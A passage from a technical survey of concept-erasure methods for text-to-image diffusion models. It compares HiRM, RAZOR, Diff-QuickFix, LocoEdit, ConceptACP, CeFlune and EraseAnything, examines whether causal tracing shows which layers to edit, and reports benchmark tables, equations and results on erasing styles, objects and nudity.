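| UCE | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.284 | 0.273 | 0.264 | 0.267 |
| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.235 | 0.263 | 0.267 |
| Few-shot unlearning | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.241 |

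Measured by CLIP score, ESD-x is by far the best at erasing the Eiffel Tower. Fuchi and Takagi reject that ranking because ESD-x's images had nothing to do with the prompt, and any unrelated image gets a low CLIP score. A model that draws a different tower gets a higher score, which counts as worse erasure, even though it has also removed the Eiffel Tower and its image is arguably more useful.

They also question whether the unedited model is the right reference for judging other concepts, since it draws Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape. The ideal reference would be a model trained from scratch without the target concept, but they lacked the resources to train one. They raise the same objection to FID and LPIPS, so they rely mainly on sample images.

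Their criticism of the score for erased concepts is convincing, but the scores for other concepts are still a reason for concern. Erasing Monet lowered the Monet score by 0.097 and the Van Gogh score by 0.057, although Van Gogh should have been unaffected. The three cross-attention and adapter methods barely changed Van Gogh's score. The ESD-x row for Monet is probably a mistake, because it matches the unedited model exactly even though the sample images had turned into photographs.

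### HiRM

Few-shot unlearning runs the U-Net during training, but an encoder method can train on text alone. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) does this with a method called HiRM. HiRM updates only the first of the text encoder's twelve blocks, but computes its loss on the last block's output.

The choice of the first block comes from causal tracing, which linked visual attributes to the encoder's earliest self-attention layer. Diff-QuickFix, an earlier method, edits a single matrix there. Lee and colleagues found that editing early layers directly worked poorly for removing nudity. Early layers seem to hold pieces of meaning that many prompts share and that later layers combine into a complete concept. HiRM therefore sets its goal in the later layers.

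For a prompt $x$ that names the target, let $h_t$ be the last block's vector at position $t$, and $T$ the number of positions. The random version, HiRM-R, draws a random direction $\hat r_t$ of length 1 for each position and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t - c\,\hat r_t\big\rVert^2.$$

The coefficient $c$, set to 500, determines the random vector's length. The gradient passes back through blocks twelve to two, which stay frozen, and updates only block one. Block one therefore learns an adjustment that the later blocks turn into the random vector.

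The semantic version, HiRM-S, replaces $c\,\hat r_t$ with the last block's vector for another prompt, usually a broader category such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious broader category, so Lee and colleagues construct a target by taking the difference between vectors for prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtracting it from the vectors of a prompt about nudity.

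Neither version trains on examples of concepts to preserve. For a style or an object, the only training text is the target's name. The loss covers all token positions equally. Read literally, the formula includes the start marker, whose vector is the same for every prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that uniform guidance may suppress information unrelated to the target, and they propose weighting the positions in future work.

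### Where HiRM's loss should act

To test their design, Lee and colleagues still trained the first block but applied the loss at different layers. They erased nudity with HiRM-R, then measured how often a detector found nudity in images from 931 I2P prompts and how well the model still generated images from 1,000 COCO captions.

| Layer where the loss acts | Images with nudity (%) | CLIP score on COCO | LPIPS on COCO |
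|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.81 | 31.0 | – |
| Block 12, self-attention output | 2.47 | 30.14 | 0.24 |
| Block 12, feed-forward output | 13.10 | 29.99 | 0.25 |
| Block 10, self-attention output | 4.40 | 30.09 | 0.26 |
| Block 4, self-attention output | 3.76 | 27.49 | 0.34 |
| Block 2, self-attention output | 3.65 | 25.76 | 0.38 |
| Block 2, feed-forward output | 0.32 | 18.70 | 0.45 |
| Block 1, feed-forward output | 0.75 | 18.72 | 0.60 |

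A loss on the text encoder's early feed-forward outputs removed nearly all nudity but ruined ordinary images. Moving the loss to the last blocks kept the CLIP score within about one point of the original. The choice of output within a block also mattered. In block twelve, 2.47% of images still contained nudity when the loss was applied to the self-attention output, compared with 13.10% when it was applied to the feed-forward output.

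Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since five runs of the chosen setup with different random seeds gave between 2.04% and 3.33%. Changing the coefficient $c$ from 300 to 700 also made little difference. The experiment supports a late loss, but it does not show that block one is the best block to train, because block one was the only block trained.

HiRM still degraded images for ordinary prompts. On 10,000 COCO captions, Lee and colleagues measured an FID of 8.05 for HiRM-R and 6.75 for HiRM-S, against 3.91 for ESD, although ESD removed less nudity. Most other denoiser methods scored worse than HiRM, including UCE at 9.77 and MACE at 12.32.

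### RAZOR

HiRM fixes the trained block in advance. In *RAZOR*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) instead choose the layers separately for each concept. They built on SLUG, which edits one critical layer per request, but consider single-layer edits brittle when the knowledge is spread over several layers. In Stable Diffusion, RAZOR edits the CLIP text encoder.

It computes two gradients for each layer $l$. The forget gradient $g_l^f$ comes from a loss on the target concept and the retain gradient $g_l^r$ from a loss on material that should survive. With $\theta_l$ as the layer's weights, the layer's score is

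$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert g_l^f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert+\varepsilon}\,\big(1-\cos(g_l^f,g_l^r)\big)^{\alpha}.$$

The fraction measures how strongly the layer affects the target relative to the layer's size, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factor in parentheses lowers the score when the two gradients point the same way, because RAZOR moves the weights up the forget gradient and the same step would then harm other concepts. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much this alignment lowers the score.

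Suppose layer A has a fraction of 0.02 and a cosine of 0.8, while layer B has a fraction of 0.01 and a cosine of 0. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 0.004 and B scores 0.01, so RAZOR ranks B higher even though A affects the target twice as much.

RAZOR edits all layers that score above a threshold, then checks whether the model has forgotten enough. If not, it recalculates the scores and adds one more layer, for at most six rounds. The update includes a retain loss and a penalty that limits drift from the original model.

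Ranjan and colleagues tested these choices on CLIP as an image classifier, using CIFAR-10. Updating all layers caused slightly more forgetting than updating only the selected ones, but accuracy on retained images was 78%, compared with 89% for the full method. Skipping the rounds that add layers made almost no difference, and retained accuracy was 88.8%. Selecting layers therefore helped much more than adding them gradually in this test, though neither result comes from generated images.

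### Results on UnlearnCanvas

The table below compares HiRM and RAZOR on UnlearnCanvas with Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Erased" is unlearning accuracy and "kept" is in-domain retain accuracy. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Component | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | denoiser | 98.58 | 80.97 | 92.15 | 55.78 |
| UCE | cross-attention | 98.40 | 60.22 | 94.31 | 39.35 |
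| MACE | cross-attention | 54.69 | 89.85 | 67.65 | 98.52 |
| SalUn | selected denoiser weights | 86.26 | 90.39 | 86.91 | 96.35 |
| SLUG | text encoder, one layer | 86.29 | 84.59 | 75.43 | 77.50 |
| Diff-QuickFix | text encoder, first block | 96.40 | 93.91 | 94.00 | 98.37 |
| HiRM-R | text encoder, first block | 95.50 | 89.31 | 93.20 | 98.18 |
| HiRM-S | text encoder, first block | 96.20 | 92.67 | 96.20 | 97.77 |
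| RAZOR | text encoder, chosen layers | 99.26 | 96.39 | 97.91 | 97.50 |

The best encoder methods erase about as much as ESD and UCE while keeping far more of the neighboring concepts, especially when the target is an object. In that case, ESD and UCE lost roughly half or more of the other objects. This is good evidence that editing the encoder is a workable way to erase a named concept, though the methods also differ in their objectives. SLUG also edits the encoder, but it scored poorly.

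The benchmark suits these methods well because its prompts name exactly what the edit targets. It can also give high scores to odd substitutions. Lee and colleagues used "Elephant" as a guiding concept for erasing objects, and elephants are not among the benchmark's twenty objects. A model that draws an elephant when asked for a dog therefore gets a perfect erasure score, though users might not consider the result acceptable.

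HiRM-S and Diff-QuickFix are nearly tied here. They differ more on nudity, where Diff-QuickFix left nudity in 7.09% of images from the same 931 prompts and lowered the CLIP score to 27.3. HiRM-R did better on both measures.

Erasing several styles at once is harder. Lee and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each of six styles and averaged them into one encoder. The combined edit erased the styles in 88.33% of cases and left accuracy on objects at 98.80%, but accuracy on the other styles fell to 65.56%. They attribute this drop to the simple averaging.

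Training the text encoder takes little memory. HiRM used 1.60 GB during training, compared with 16.30 GB for ESD, 10.66 GB for MACE and 6.47 GB for UCE. Ranjan and colleagues measured time and memory for a different set of methods. RAZOR took 78 seconds and 4.2 GB, SLUG 39 seconds and 3.6 GB, UCE 434 seconds and 5.1 GB, and ESD 6,163 seconds and 17.8 GB. The edited weights take up 0.06 GB for RAZOR and 4.30 GB for ESD.

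A model with an edited text encoder can fail to finish a picture of the target that the original model began, even though its denoiser is unchanged. Lee and colleagues repeated the completion test of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues with HiRM-S. After the original model had run the first five steps, a classifier recognized the concept in 9.4% of the finished pictures, less than a third of the share for either ESD-x or ESD-u. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%, about ten points above both. The denoiser can still draw the concept, but the text vectors probably steer it toward the substitute for the remaining 45 steps, and guidance amplifies the effect.

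### Which layers to update

Researchers disagree about which part of the encoder to train. Lee and colleagues train the first block, following the causal tracing results. Fuchi and Takagi tried to erase Snoopy by training only the first self-attention layer, but this failed both with just its output matrix and with all four of its matrices. Training only the feed-forward layers erased him by the end of the fifth pass, and adding the last self-attention layer erased him sooner. Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the encoder stores its knowledge mainly in the feed-forward layers, as earlier studies had suggested for language models.

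The two results conflict less than they seem to. HiRM trains the whole first block, including its feed-forward layer, which Fuchi and Takagi also update. The four matrices of one self-attention layer hold about 2.4 million weights, while the feed-forward layers of all twelve blocks hold about 57 million. Fuchi and Takagi used the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so ten steps at 0.00001 change a weight by about 0.0001 at most. HiRM trains for up to 40 passes on styles at five times that learning rate. Fuchi and Takagi's first-layer test may have failed because it changed few weights, and changed each one only slightly.

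A layer that is sufficient for one objective can also be useless for another. Gradient ascent only makes the U-Net's predictions worse, so a tiny edit in one layer can easily leave the model able to draw Snoopy. HiRM and Diff-QuickFix instead change the early weights until the encoder produces a specific vector.

RAZOR's selection rule implies that no fixed layer is right for every concept. The best support for this is that RAZOR outperforms SLUG, which edits a single layer. However, RAZOR also adds a retain loss and a drift penalty during the update, and these could account for part of the gap.

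## Can causal tracing show which layers to edit?

Causal tracing finds layers whose output alone can restore a concept after noise has removed it from the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.x it identified one text encoder layer, and editing that layer removes named styles and objects in under a second. However, it is unreliable as a general guide to which layers to edit. Most cross-attention layers scored poorly even though many methods edit them successfully, and no single layer stood out in SDXL's text encoders.

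### How a trace works

Researchers had already used this kind of analysis to look for facts inside language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. To trace Van Gogh's style in "a house in the style of Van Gogh", they compare three runs of the model:

1. The clean run generates the image normally.
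2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the token embeddings of "van" and "gogh", so the image no longer follows that part of the prompt.
3. The restored run uses the same noisy embeddings but overwrites one layer's output with the output that the layer had in the clean run. For a U-Net layer, this happens at every sampling step.

If the style returns in the third run, the restored layer carries enough information to produce it. Basu and colleagues ran this test on each of 70 parts of the U-Net: 16 cross-attention, 16 self-attention and 16 feed-forward layers, and 22 convolutional blocks. In the text encoder, they tested the self-attention and feed-forward layers of all twelve blocks, restoring one token's vector at a time.

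They measure recovery with the CLIP score between the image and the original caption $c$. The effect of layer $l$ is

$$\big|\,\text{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}_l, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|.$$

If the corrupted image scores 0.18 and restoring a layer raises the score to 0.27, the layer's effect is 0.09. The corrupted score is the same for every layer, so the researchers could rank layers by the restored score alone. To set a cutoff for recovery, they asked people to judge restored images for ten prompts per attribute. They kept the layers that worked for all ten and used the lowest average score among them.

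The main experiment used 560 prompts about styles, 560 about colors, 168 about objects and 56 about actions, such as "a tiger running". The researchers left out viewpoint and counting because the unedited model often gets them wrong, so there is nothing reliable to restore.

### One layer in the text encoder, many in the U-Net

In the U-Net, many layers could restore a concept, and which ones did depended on the attribute. Most were in the upsampling path. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colors or actions. The bottleneck cross-attention layer restored only actions. One convolutional block in the downsampling path restored objects, and a nearby feed-forward layer restored colors. The other cross-attention layers mattered little.

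The convolutional block could restore an object even when Basu and colleagues replaced the whole text input with noise in every cross-attention layer after that block.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last token of the concept's name. The larger CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the same result. In language models, similar traces had pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

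A plausible reason is that this layer is the first to combine the tokens of a name. Before it, the vector for "gogh" contains nothing about "van". Its output also passes through all the remaining blocks and can reach every later token, so a correct signal there can spread the furthest.

### Diff-QuickFix

Basu and colleagues used this result to design Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in the text encoder. This is the output matrix, $W_{out}$, which the first self-attention layer multiplies its result by in its last step. It has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 weights, less than half a percent of the text encoder.

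The user supplies pairs of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the name, and $v_i$ is the output that the original matrix $W'_{out}$ gives for the substitute. The new matrix minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\lVert W_{out}k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W_{out}-W'_{out}\rVert^2,$$

and the solution is

$$W_{out} = \Big(\lambda W'_{out} + \sum_i v_ik_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_ik_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

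This applies TIME's objective to the text encoder instead of cross-attention, and it has the same side effect of changing the matrix's output for other vectors in proportion to their overlap with the erased concept's vector.

The edit takes less than a second, and Basu and colleagues estimate that it is 1,000 times faster than ESD and concept ablation. Judged by CLIP score, it removed styles and objects about as well as those methods. They also erased the styles of 50 artists at once, which lowered the CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Scores for neighboring concepts, such as Monet after erasing Van Gogh, barely changed.

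The same method can replace outdated facts. For "President of the United States", the 2022 model drew Donald Trump by default, although Joe Biden was then in office. After the edit, the score for Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

The most direct test of the trace applied the same edit to the self-attention layers of the other eleven blocks. After each of those edits, the images still matched the concept that was meant to be erased. This is good evidence that the traced layer was the right choice for this edit, but the test covered only self-attention layers and one editing rule.

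The edit is also tied to particular tokens. After Basu and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it, because the prompt shares no tokens with his name.

### Restoring a layer and editing it are different tests

Restoring one layer shows whether that layer is enough to bring a concept back, but erasure requires finding a layer the concept can't appear without. For example, if layers A and B can each carry a signal for "dog", restoring either one could bring the concept back, but editing only one could leave the other to produce it.

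| How the network works | Restore only A | Edit only A |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough to draw a dog | the dog returns | the dog remains, because B still carries it |
| The network needs both layers | the dog stays missing | the dog disappears |

Causal tracing can identify a layer where editing has no effect, and it can miss a layer where editing would work. The U-Net seems to contain both kinds of layer.

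Several convolutional and self-attention layers can each restore an object on their own, so Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that an editor would have to change all of them. They add that nonlinear operations inside these layers rule out a closed-form solution.

Cross-attention resembles the second case. Every cross-attention layer receives the prompt separately, so restoring one leaves fifteen that still receive the corrupted prompt. We would therefore expect each layer to score low, even though the prompt can enter the denoiser only through these layers. UCE edits all sixteen together and removes named objects very effectively.

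A trace also measures activations, while fine-tuning changes weights. The copied activations come from a run that is already generating the dog, so a restored layer may be passing on a partly finished picture. This could explain why restoring the convolutional block brought objects back without any information from the prompt. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the block's weights store what dogs look like.

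The text encoder is another counterexample. Fuchi and Takagi erased Snoopy by training only the text encoder's feed-forward layers, even though the trace found nothing important in them.

### Diff-QuickFix on nudity

Lee and colleagues tested whether editing the traced layer also works for nudity, a less clearly defined concept. Diff-QuickFix cut the share of images with nudity from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. The LPIPS distance from the original model's images was 0.34, compared with 0.24 for their own method, HiRM-R. Training the first block until its output matched random vectors left nudity in only 0.75% of images, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187, so the model largely stopped following ordinary captions.

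Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it comes from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible. An edit that acts on these cues one by one also affects harmless prompts that share them.

All three edits changed the first block but did very different amounts of damage. Finding a layer where an edit can work is therefore only part of the problem, because the objective and where in the network it applies also matter.

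### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Causal tracing also gave less useful results on newer models. In a 2024 study, Basu and colleagues traced SDXL, which uses two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 language encoder. Neither model had a single important place in its text encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore a concept, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net did so strongly.

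They therefore developed LocoGen, which tests cross-attention directly. Normally every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, but LocoGen gives a few neighboring layers the vectors of a different prompt. For "a house in the style of Van Gogh", two layers might receive a prompt about a generic painting while the other fourteen receive the original. If the brushwork disappears, those two layers control the style.

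The method tries every run of $m$ adjacent layers and keeps the run that most lowers the CLIP score for the original prompt. It starts with a small $m$ and increases it until some run passes a threshold. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search short, because SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers contain 66 runs of five but more than 12 million possible sets of five.

This test resembles an erasure much more closely than a trace does, because changing a layer's text input and changing its key and value matrices both alter the keys and values the layer computes. LocoEdit, the companion editing method, then applies a closed-form edit like TIME's to the key and value matrices of only the chosen layers.

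The table gives the first layer of each run for style and objects. The runs were two to five layers long.

| Model | Text encoder | Style | Objects | Closed-form edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one CLIP encoder | 8 | 6 | works |
| OpenJourney, a model with a similar design | one CLIP encoder | 8 | 6 | works |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one larger CLIP encoder | 8 | 8 | works, with less effect on style |
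| SDXL | two CLIP encoders | 45 | 15 | works, with less effect on style |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | fails |

OpenJourney was fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, which did not change which layers were important. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the location of these layers depends more on a model's architecture than on its training images. The layer numbers are hard to match to the network because the published lists for the smaller models count each layer's key and value matrices separately.

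To evaluate LocoGen, five people compared 132 pairs of images and rated how much the attribute had changed, from 1 (no change) to 5 (maximum change). Basu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1. Only 37.5% of the ratings for style were 4 or 5, compared with 62.2% for objects and 86.7% for facts. The selected layers clearly influence style, but other layers seem to contribute as well.

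Finding the right layers doesn't guarantee a successful edit. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers that controlled the generated images, although they varied by prompt. Van Gogh's style was controlled by consecutive layers starting at layer 12, and Monet's by consecutive layers starting at layer 16. But closed-form edits to these layers produced images that didn't make sense.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to T5, in which every token receives information from the tokens on both sides. In CLIP, information moves only forward, so the last token of a name contains information about the whole name. LocoEdit redirects only that token. In T5, other tokens also contain information about the name, and redirecting all of them could destroy much of the prompt.

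### Whether localization improves the edit

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit was about as good as Diff-QuickFix, ESD and concept ablation on styles and slightly worse on objects, and it was better than Diff-QuickFix on facts. CLIP scores on 320 ordinary prompts differed only slightly. The unedited model scored 30.04. After a style edit, the score was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with Diff-QuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with Diff-QuickFix.

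The more useful comparison applies LocoEdit's update either to the selected layers or to all cross-attention layers, which isolates the choice of layers because the editing rule stays the same. Basu and colleagues report that editing only the selected layers worked better for objects and facts, because updating every layer sometimes produced the wrong image. The evidence is sample images for a few prompts, without scores, and the claim does not cover styles.

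They also tried to narrow the search from layers to single neurons. For each of the 1,280 outputs of the key and value matrices in the selected layers, they compared activations on prompts that name an artist with activations on prompts that don't. They ranked the neurons by the size of this difference and switched off the top ones during generation. Switching off 50 or 100 neurons removed much of the style, but image quality fell as they switched off more, probably because the same neurons also served other concepts.

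### Evidence from language models

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested much more thoroughly whether tracing shows where to edit, though in language models. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. They traced each fact through the model's feed-forward layers, then used an editing method called ROME to replace it with a false one. For example, an edit might change the country of a university in Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They repeated each edit at nine layers.

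ROME's developers chose layer 6 because traces averaged over many facts pointed to that part of the network. But facts that traced strongly to layer 6 were slightly harder to change there than facts that traced elsewhere, when they should have been easier if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing strength and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

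The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Some layers are therefore much better to edit than others, but knowing a fact's tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success once the layer is known.

Replacing a fact might differ too much from finding one, so the researchers tried other editing methods and goals, including erasure, which lowered the probability of the correct answer. Across all of them, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was strongest when the edit started from the same noisy input as the trace and tried to recover the correct answer. It was weak even then, but it fits the idea that a localization test helps more when it resembles the edit.

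Edits with ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, including layers where tracing found no information about the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across the network's layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

Causal tracing did help identify which token's representation to edit, and ROME works better on the last token of the subject than on other tokens. Diff-QuickFix and LocoEdit also target that token.

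These results may not fully apply to image models. The experiments covered only short factual sentences and feed-forward layers in two language models. The comparison also requires different facts to trace to different layers, but in Stable Diffusion's text encoder every concept traced to the same layer. Diff-QuickFix worked at that layer and failed at the other eleven self-attention layers, so localization helped there. The language-model results seem more relevant to the U-Net, where many layers can restore a concept.

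### Choosing layers by features

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are the wrong unit to search for, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They use sparse autoencoders, as Nan and colleagues did for text vectors, hoping that each learned feature represents only one thing. Their main experiments use SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four sampling steps.

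Other researchers had earlier trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of this model's U-Net and found a different role for each. A downsampling block mostly set the composition, the bottleneck handled low-level meaning, and two upsampling blocks added details and refined color and style. Xiahou and colleagues examined the strongest features for an image containing nudity and found the relevant ones in the composition block.

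Their method, ConceptACP, first selects the block whose features respond most to the target concept. It then changes that block in four steps:

1. Run the model on a small set of prompts that contain the target and save the block's inputs and outputs at selected sampling steps.
2. Rewrite what the block adds to the image as a combination of features.
3. Weaken the features linked to the target and convert the result back into an output for the block.
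4. Fine-tune only that block to give the corrected output for the original input.

The correction is stored in the weights, so the finished model no longer needs the autoencoder. This also avoids slowing image generation. SAeUron, which suppresses such features while the model runs, made generation 73% slower in one test. Training uses the saved activations instead of repeated denoising, which reduced the computation by 46.4%.

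Xiahou and colleagues tested four concepts and report that, in one-step generation, the share of images without the target was on average 36.34 percentage points higher with their method than with the best competing method. They also report gains on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the competing methods have different training objectives, so the improvement could come from the corrected outputs as well as from the choice of block. Their "cross-attention block" also contains self-attention and feed-forward layers, so the result is not evidence for editing cross-attention alone.

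### Choosing layers by how they respond

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a procedure from brain imaging. To find the brain regions involved in a task, researchers scan people during the task and at rest, then look for regions whose activity differs. The paper's method, CeFlune, treats a prompt that names the concept as the task and an empty prompt as rest. It measures every linear layer in the denoiser, including those in attention and feed-forward layers.

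For a layer $l$ with input $h^{in}$ and output $h^{out}$, the response is

$$a_l = \psi(h^{out}) - \psi(h^{in}).$$

The function $\psi$ measures how widely activity is spread across a tensor's entries. It divides each entry's absolute value by the tensor's Euclidean norm, sums the results, and multiplies by the fraction of entries that are not close to zero. The vector $(1,0,0,0)$ gives 0.25, and $(1,1,1,1)$ gives 2. A layer therefore has a large response if its output is much less concentrated than its input.

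CeFlune records this response at every sampling step, averages it over several random seeds, and compares the resulting curves for the concept and the empty prompt. It selects the layers whose two curves are not significantly correlated and trains only those. The loss combines a negative-guidance target like ESD's with terms that limit other changes and push each selected layer's response toward its resting value.

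Unlike causal tracing, this procedure only observes the model, so it can pick out layers that respond to a concept but aren't necessary for drawing it. The empty prompt is also a loose baseline, because a layer may respond differently to "a parachute" just because that prompt contains text. Adding a prompt about a different object would separate layers that respond to parachutes from layers that respond to text in general. Correlation also misses any layer whose response rises by the same amount at every step, because the two curves are still perfectly correlated.

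Li and colleagues nevertheless report that CeFlune balances erasure and preservation well across six concepts, compared with 15 other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11 on Stable Diffusion 3. Because CeFlune needs only linear layers, it also applies to models without a U-Net. As with ConceptACP, the competing methods differ in their objectives as well as in the layers they change, so training an equal number of randomly chosen layers with CeFlune's own losses would better test whether its selection matters.

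## What changes in models without separate cross-attention layers?

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux process the prompt and the picture in one shared attention operation, so developers can't train only the layers that process the prompt. The nearest substitute is to train only the matrices that act on text tokens. This can erase concepts on Flux, but published results differ on how well it works. As in U-Nets, ESD-u removes more nudity than ESD-x, but ESD-x no longer seems to protect other artists' styles.

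### How joint attention works

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer, which processes its input as lists of tokens. Each patch of two by two cells in the latent becomes an image token, and the prompt supplies the text tokens. Stable Diffusion 3 encodes the prompt with two CLIP models and the larger T5 encoder. Flux uses T5 to produce the sequence of text vectors and one CLIP model to produce a single vector for the whole prompt. It combines the CLIP vector with the step number to adjust the features in its blocks.

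Let $c$ be the text features and $z$ the image features that enter a block. Each kind has its own matrices, and the block stacks the results:

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}W_Q^{\text{text}}c\\ W_Q^{\text{image}}z\end{bmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}W_K^{\text{text}}c\\ W_K^{\text{image}}z\end{bmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{bmatrix}W_V^{\text{text}}c\\ W_V^{\text{image}}z\end{bmatrix}.$$

The usual attention formula then runs once on the stacked matrices, so every token can attend to every other token. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses 512 by 512 images and 256 text positions. Each image has a 64 by 64 latent and therefore 1,024 patches, so the attention table is 1,280 by 1,280 and has four parts.

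| Tokens that read | Tokens they read from | Cells | Counterpart in a U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Text | 262,144 | cross-attention |
| Image | Image | 1,048,576 | self-attention |
| Text | Text | 65,536 | none |
| Text | Image | 262,144 | none |

In a U-Net, the vector for "Gogh" is the same in all sixteen cross-attention layers and at every sampling step. In Flux, each block updates both the text vectors and the image vectors and passes them on, so the text vectors change from block to block as they take in information from the image.

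Flux has 19 of these blocks, called dual-stream blocks. It then has 38 single-stream blocks, which use one set of matrices for both text and image tokens.

### Why ESD-x and ESD-u have no exact counterpart

In joint attention, one matrix can belong to several parts of the table. The image query matrix determines how a patch attends to both the prompt and other patches, so it serves both cross-attention and self-attention. The text key and value matrices are closest to those of cross-attention, but other text tokens also attend to the keys and values they produce, so editing these matrices changes the text vectors that later blocks receive. The single-stream blocks use the same matrices for text and image tokens.

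*FlowErase-OPD* (2026), a study of models like Flux, still describes ESD-u as training the layers outside cross-attention. *GEM* (2026), which tested erasure on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, acknowledges that the choice of weights for ESD is less established on these models. It also had to set the number of training steps by target: 500 for nudity, 200 for protected characters and 100 for celebrities.

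Closed-form edits such as UCE rely on fixed text vectors, but in Flux the vector for a word differs between blocks, denoising steps and images. A matrix that is exact for one of these vectors is only approximate for the others.

Suppressing attention to a word also has a different effect in these models. Suppose a patch gives a weight of 0.1 to the target word, 0.2 to other text tokens and 0.7 to image tokens. If the word's weight drops to zero and the other scores stay the same, the other text tokens rise to 0.22 and the image tokens to 0.78. Most of the freed weight goes to image tokens, which may already show the concept if earlier blocks have started to generate it, whereas in cross-attention all of it would go to other text tokens.

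### The weights that EraseAnything trains

Gao and colleagues train a LoRA on the text query and key matrices in the dual-stream blocks. An appendix to their paper also includes the image query and key matrices, so the exact set is unclear. They leave out the value matrices because these proved numerically sensitive. Training therefore mainly changes which tokens attend to the target word, whereas UCE also changes what the word contributes to those tokens.

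The erasure loss has two parts. One adapts ESD to flow matching, the training scheme that Flux uses. In flow matching, a noisy latent is a simple mixture of the clean latent $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$, and the model predicts the velocity $v$ that leads from one to the other:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0 = \frac{\epsilon - x_t}{1-t}.$$

When two predictions share the same noisy latent $x_t$ and timestep $t$, their difference in velocity is their difference in noise divided by $1-t$. The ESD target therefore keeps its form, with velocities in place of noise predictions.

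The effect on the finished image may be weaker, though. Stable Diffusion's sampler computes a separate unconditional prediction and multiplies its difference from the conditional one by 7.5, which amplifies the learned push away from the concept. Flux.1 [dev], the version most researchers edit, is distilled to imitate guidance in a single run per step, so its sampler may amplify that push less.

The second part of the loss adds up the attention weights in the target word's columns. This resembles the loss in *Forget-Me-Not*, but without the squares, so the gradient shrinks more slowly as the weights get small. When a word's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the gradient with respect to its pre-softmax score shrinks by a factor of about 7, compared with about 70 for the squared loss. The columns also include entries from the rows for other text tokens, so the loss penalizes attention from those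 tokens to the target word.

Gao and colleagues first tried setting these columns to zero without any training. This failed when the word was misspelled, and also when it appeared twice in a prompt, even though they zeroed the columns for both occurrences. Other tokens probably carried the concept, since T5 passes information between tokens in both directions.

Keeping the word in the same position throughout training led to overfitting, so they shuffle the prompt's words at every step. They justify this by showing that Flux draws similar pictures from shuffled prompts. But their main example is a single prompt about nudity, and its shuffled versions alternated between explicit and ordinary images, so word order may matter more than they suggest.

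### Protecting other concepts when T5 reads the prompt

UCE's preserve list and the neighbor search for dog breeds both rely on text vectors to represent how concepts relate. T5's vectors for single words represent this poorly. When Gao and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl".

They instead ask the language model GPT-4o for three unrelated concepts and take one synonym from a dictionary tool. A contrastive loss is meant to make the target's attention map resemble those of the unrelated concepts and differ from the synonym's:

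$$\mathcal{L}_{rsc} = \log\frac{\sum_i \exp(F\cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)}{\exp(F\cdot F^{syn}/\tau)}.$$

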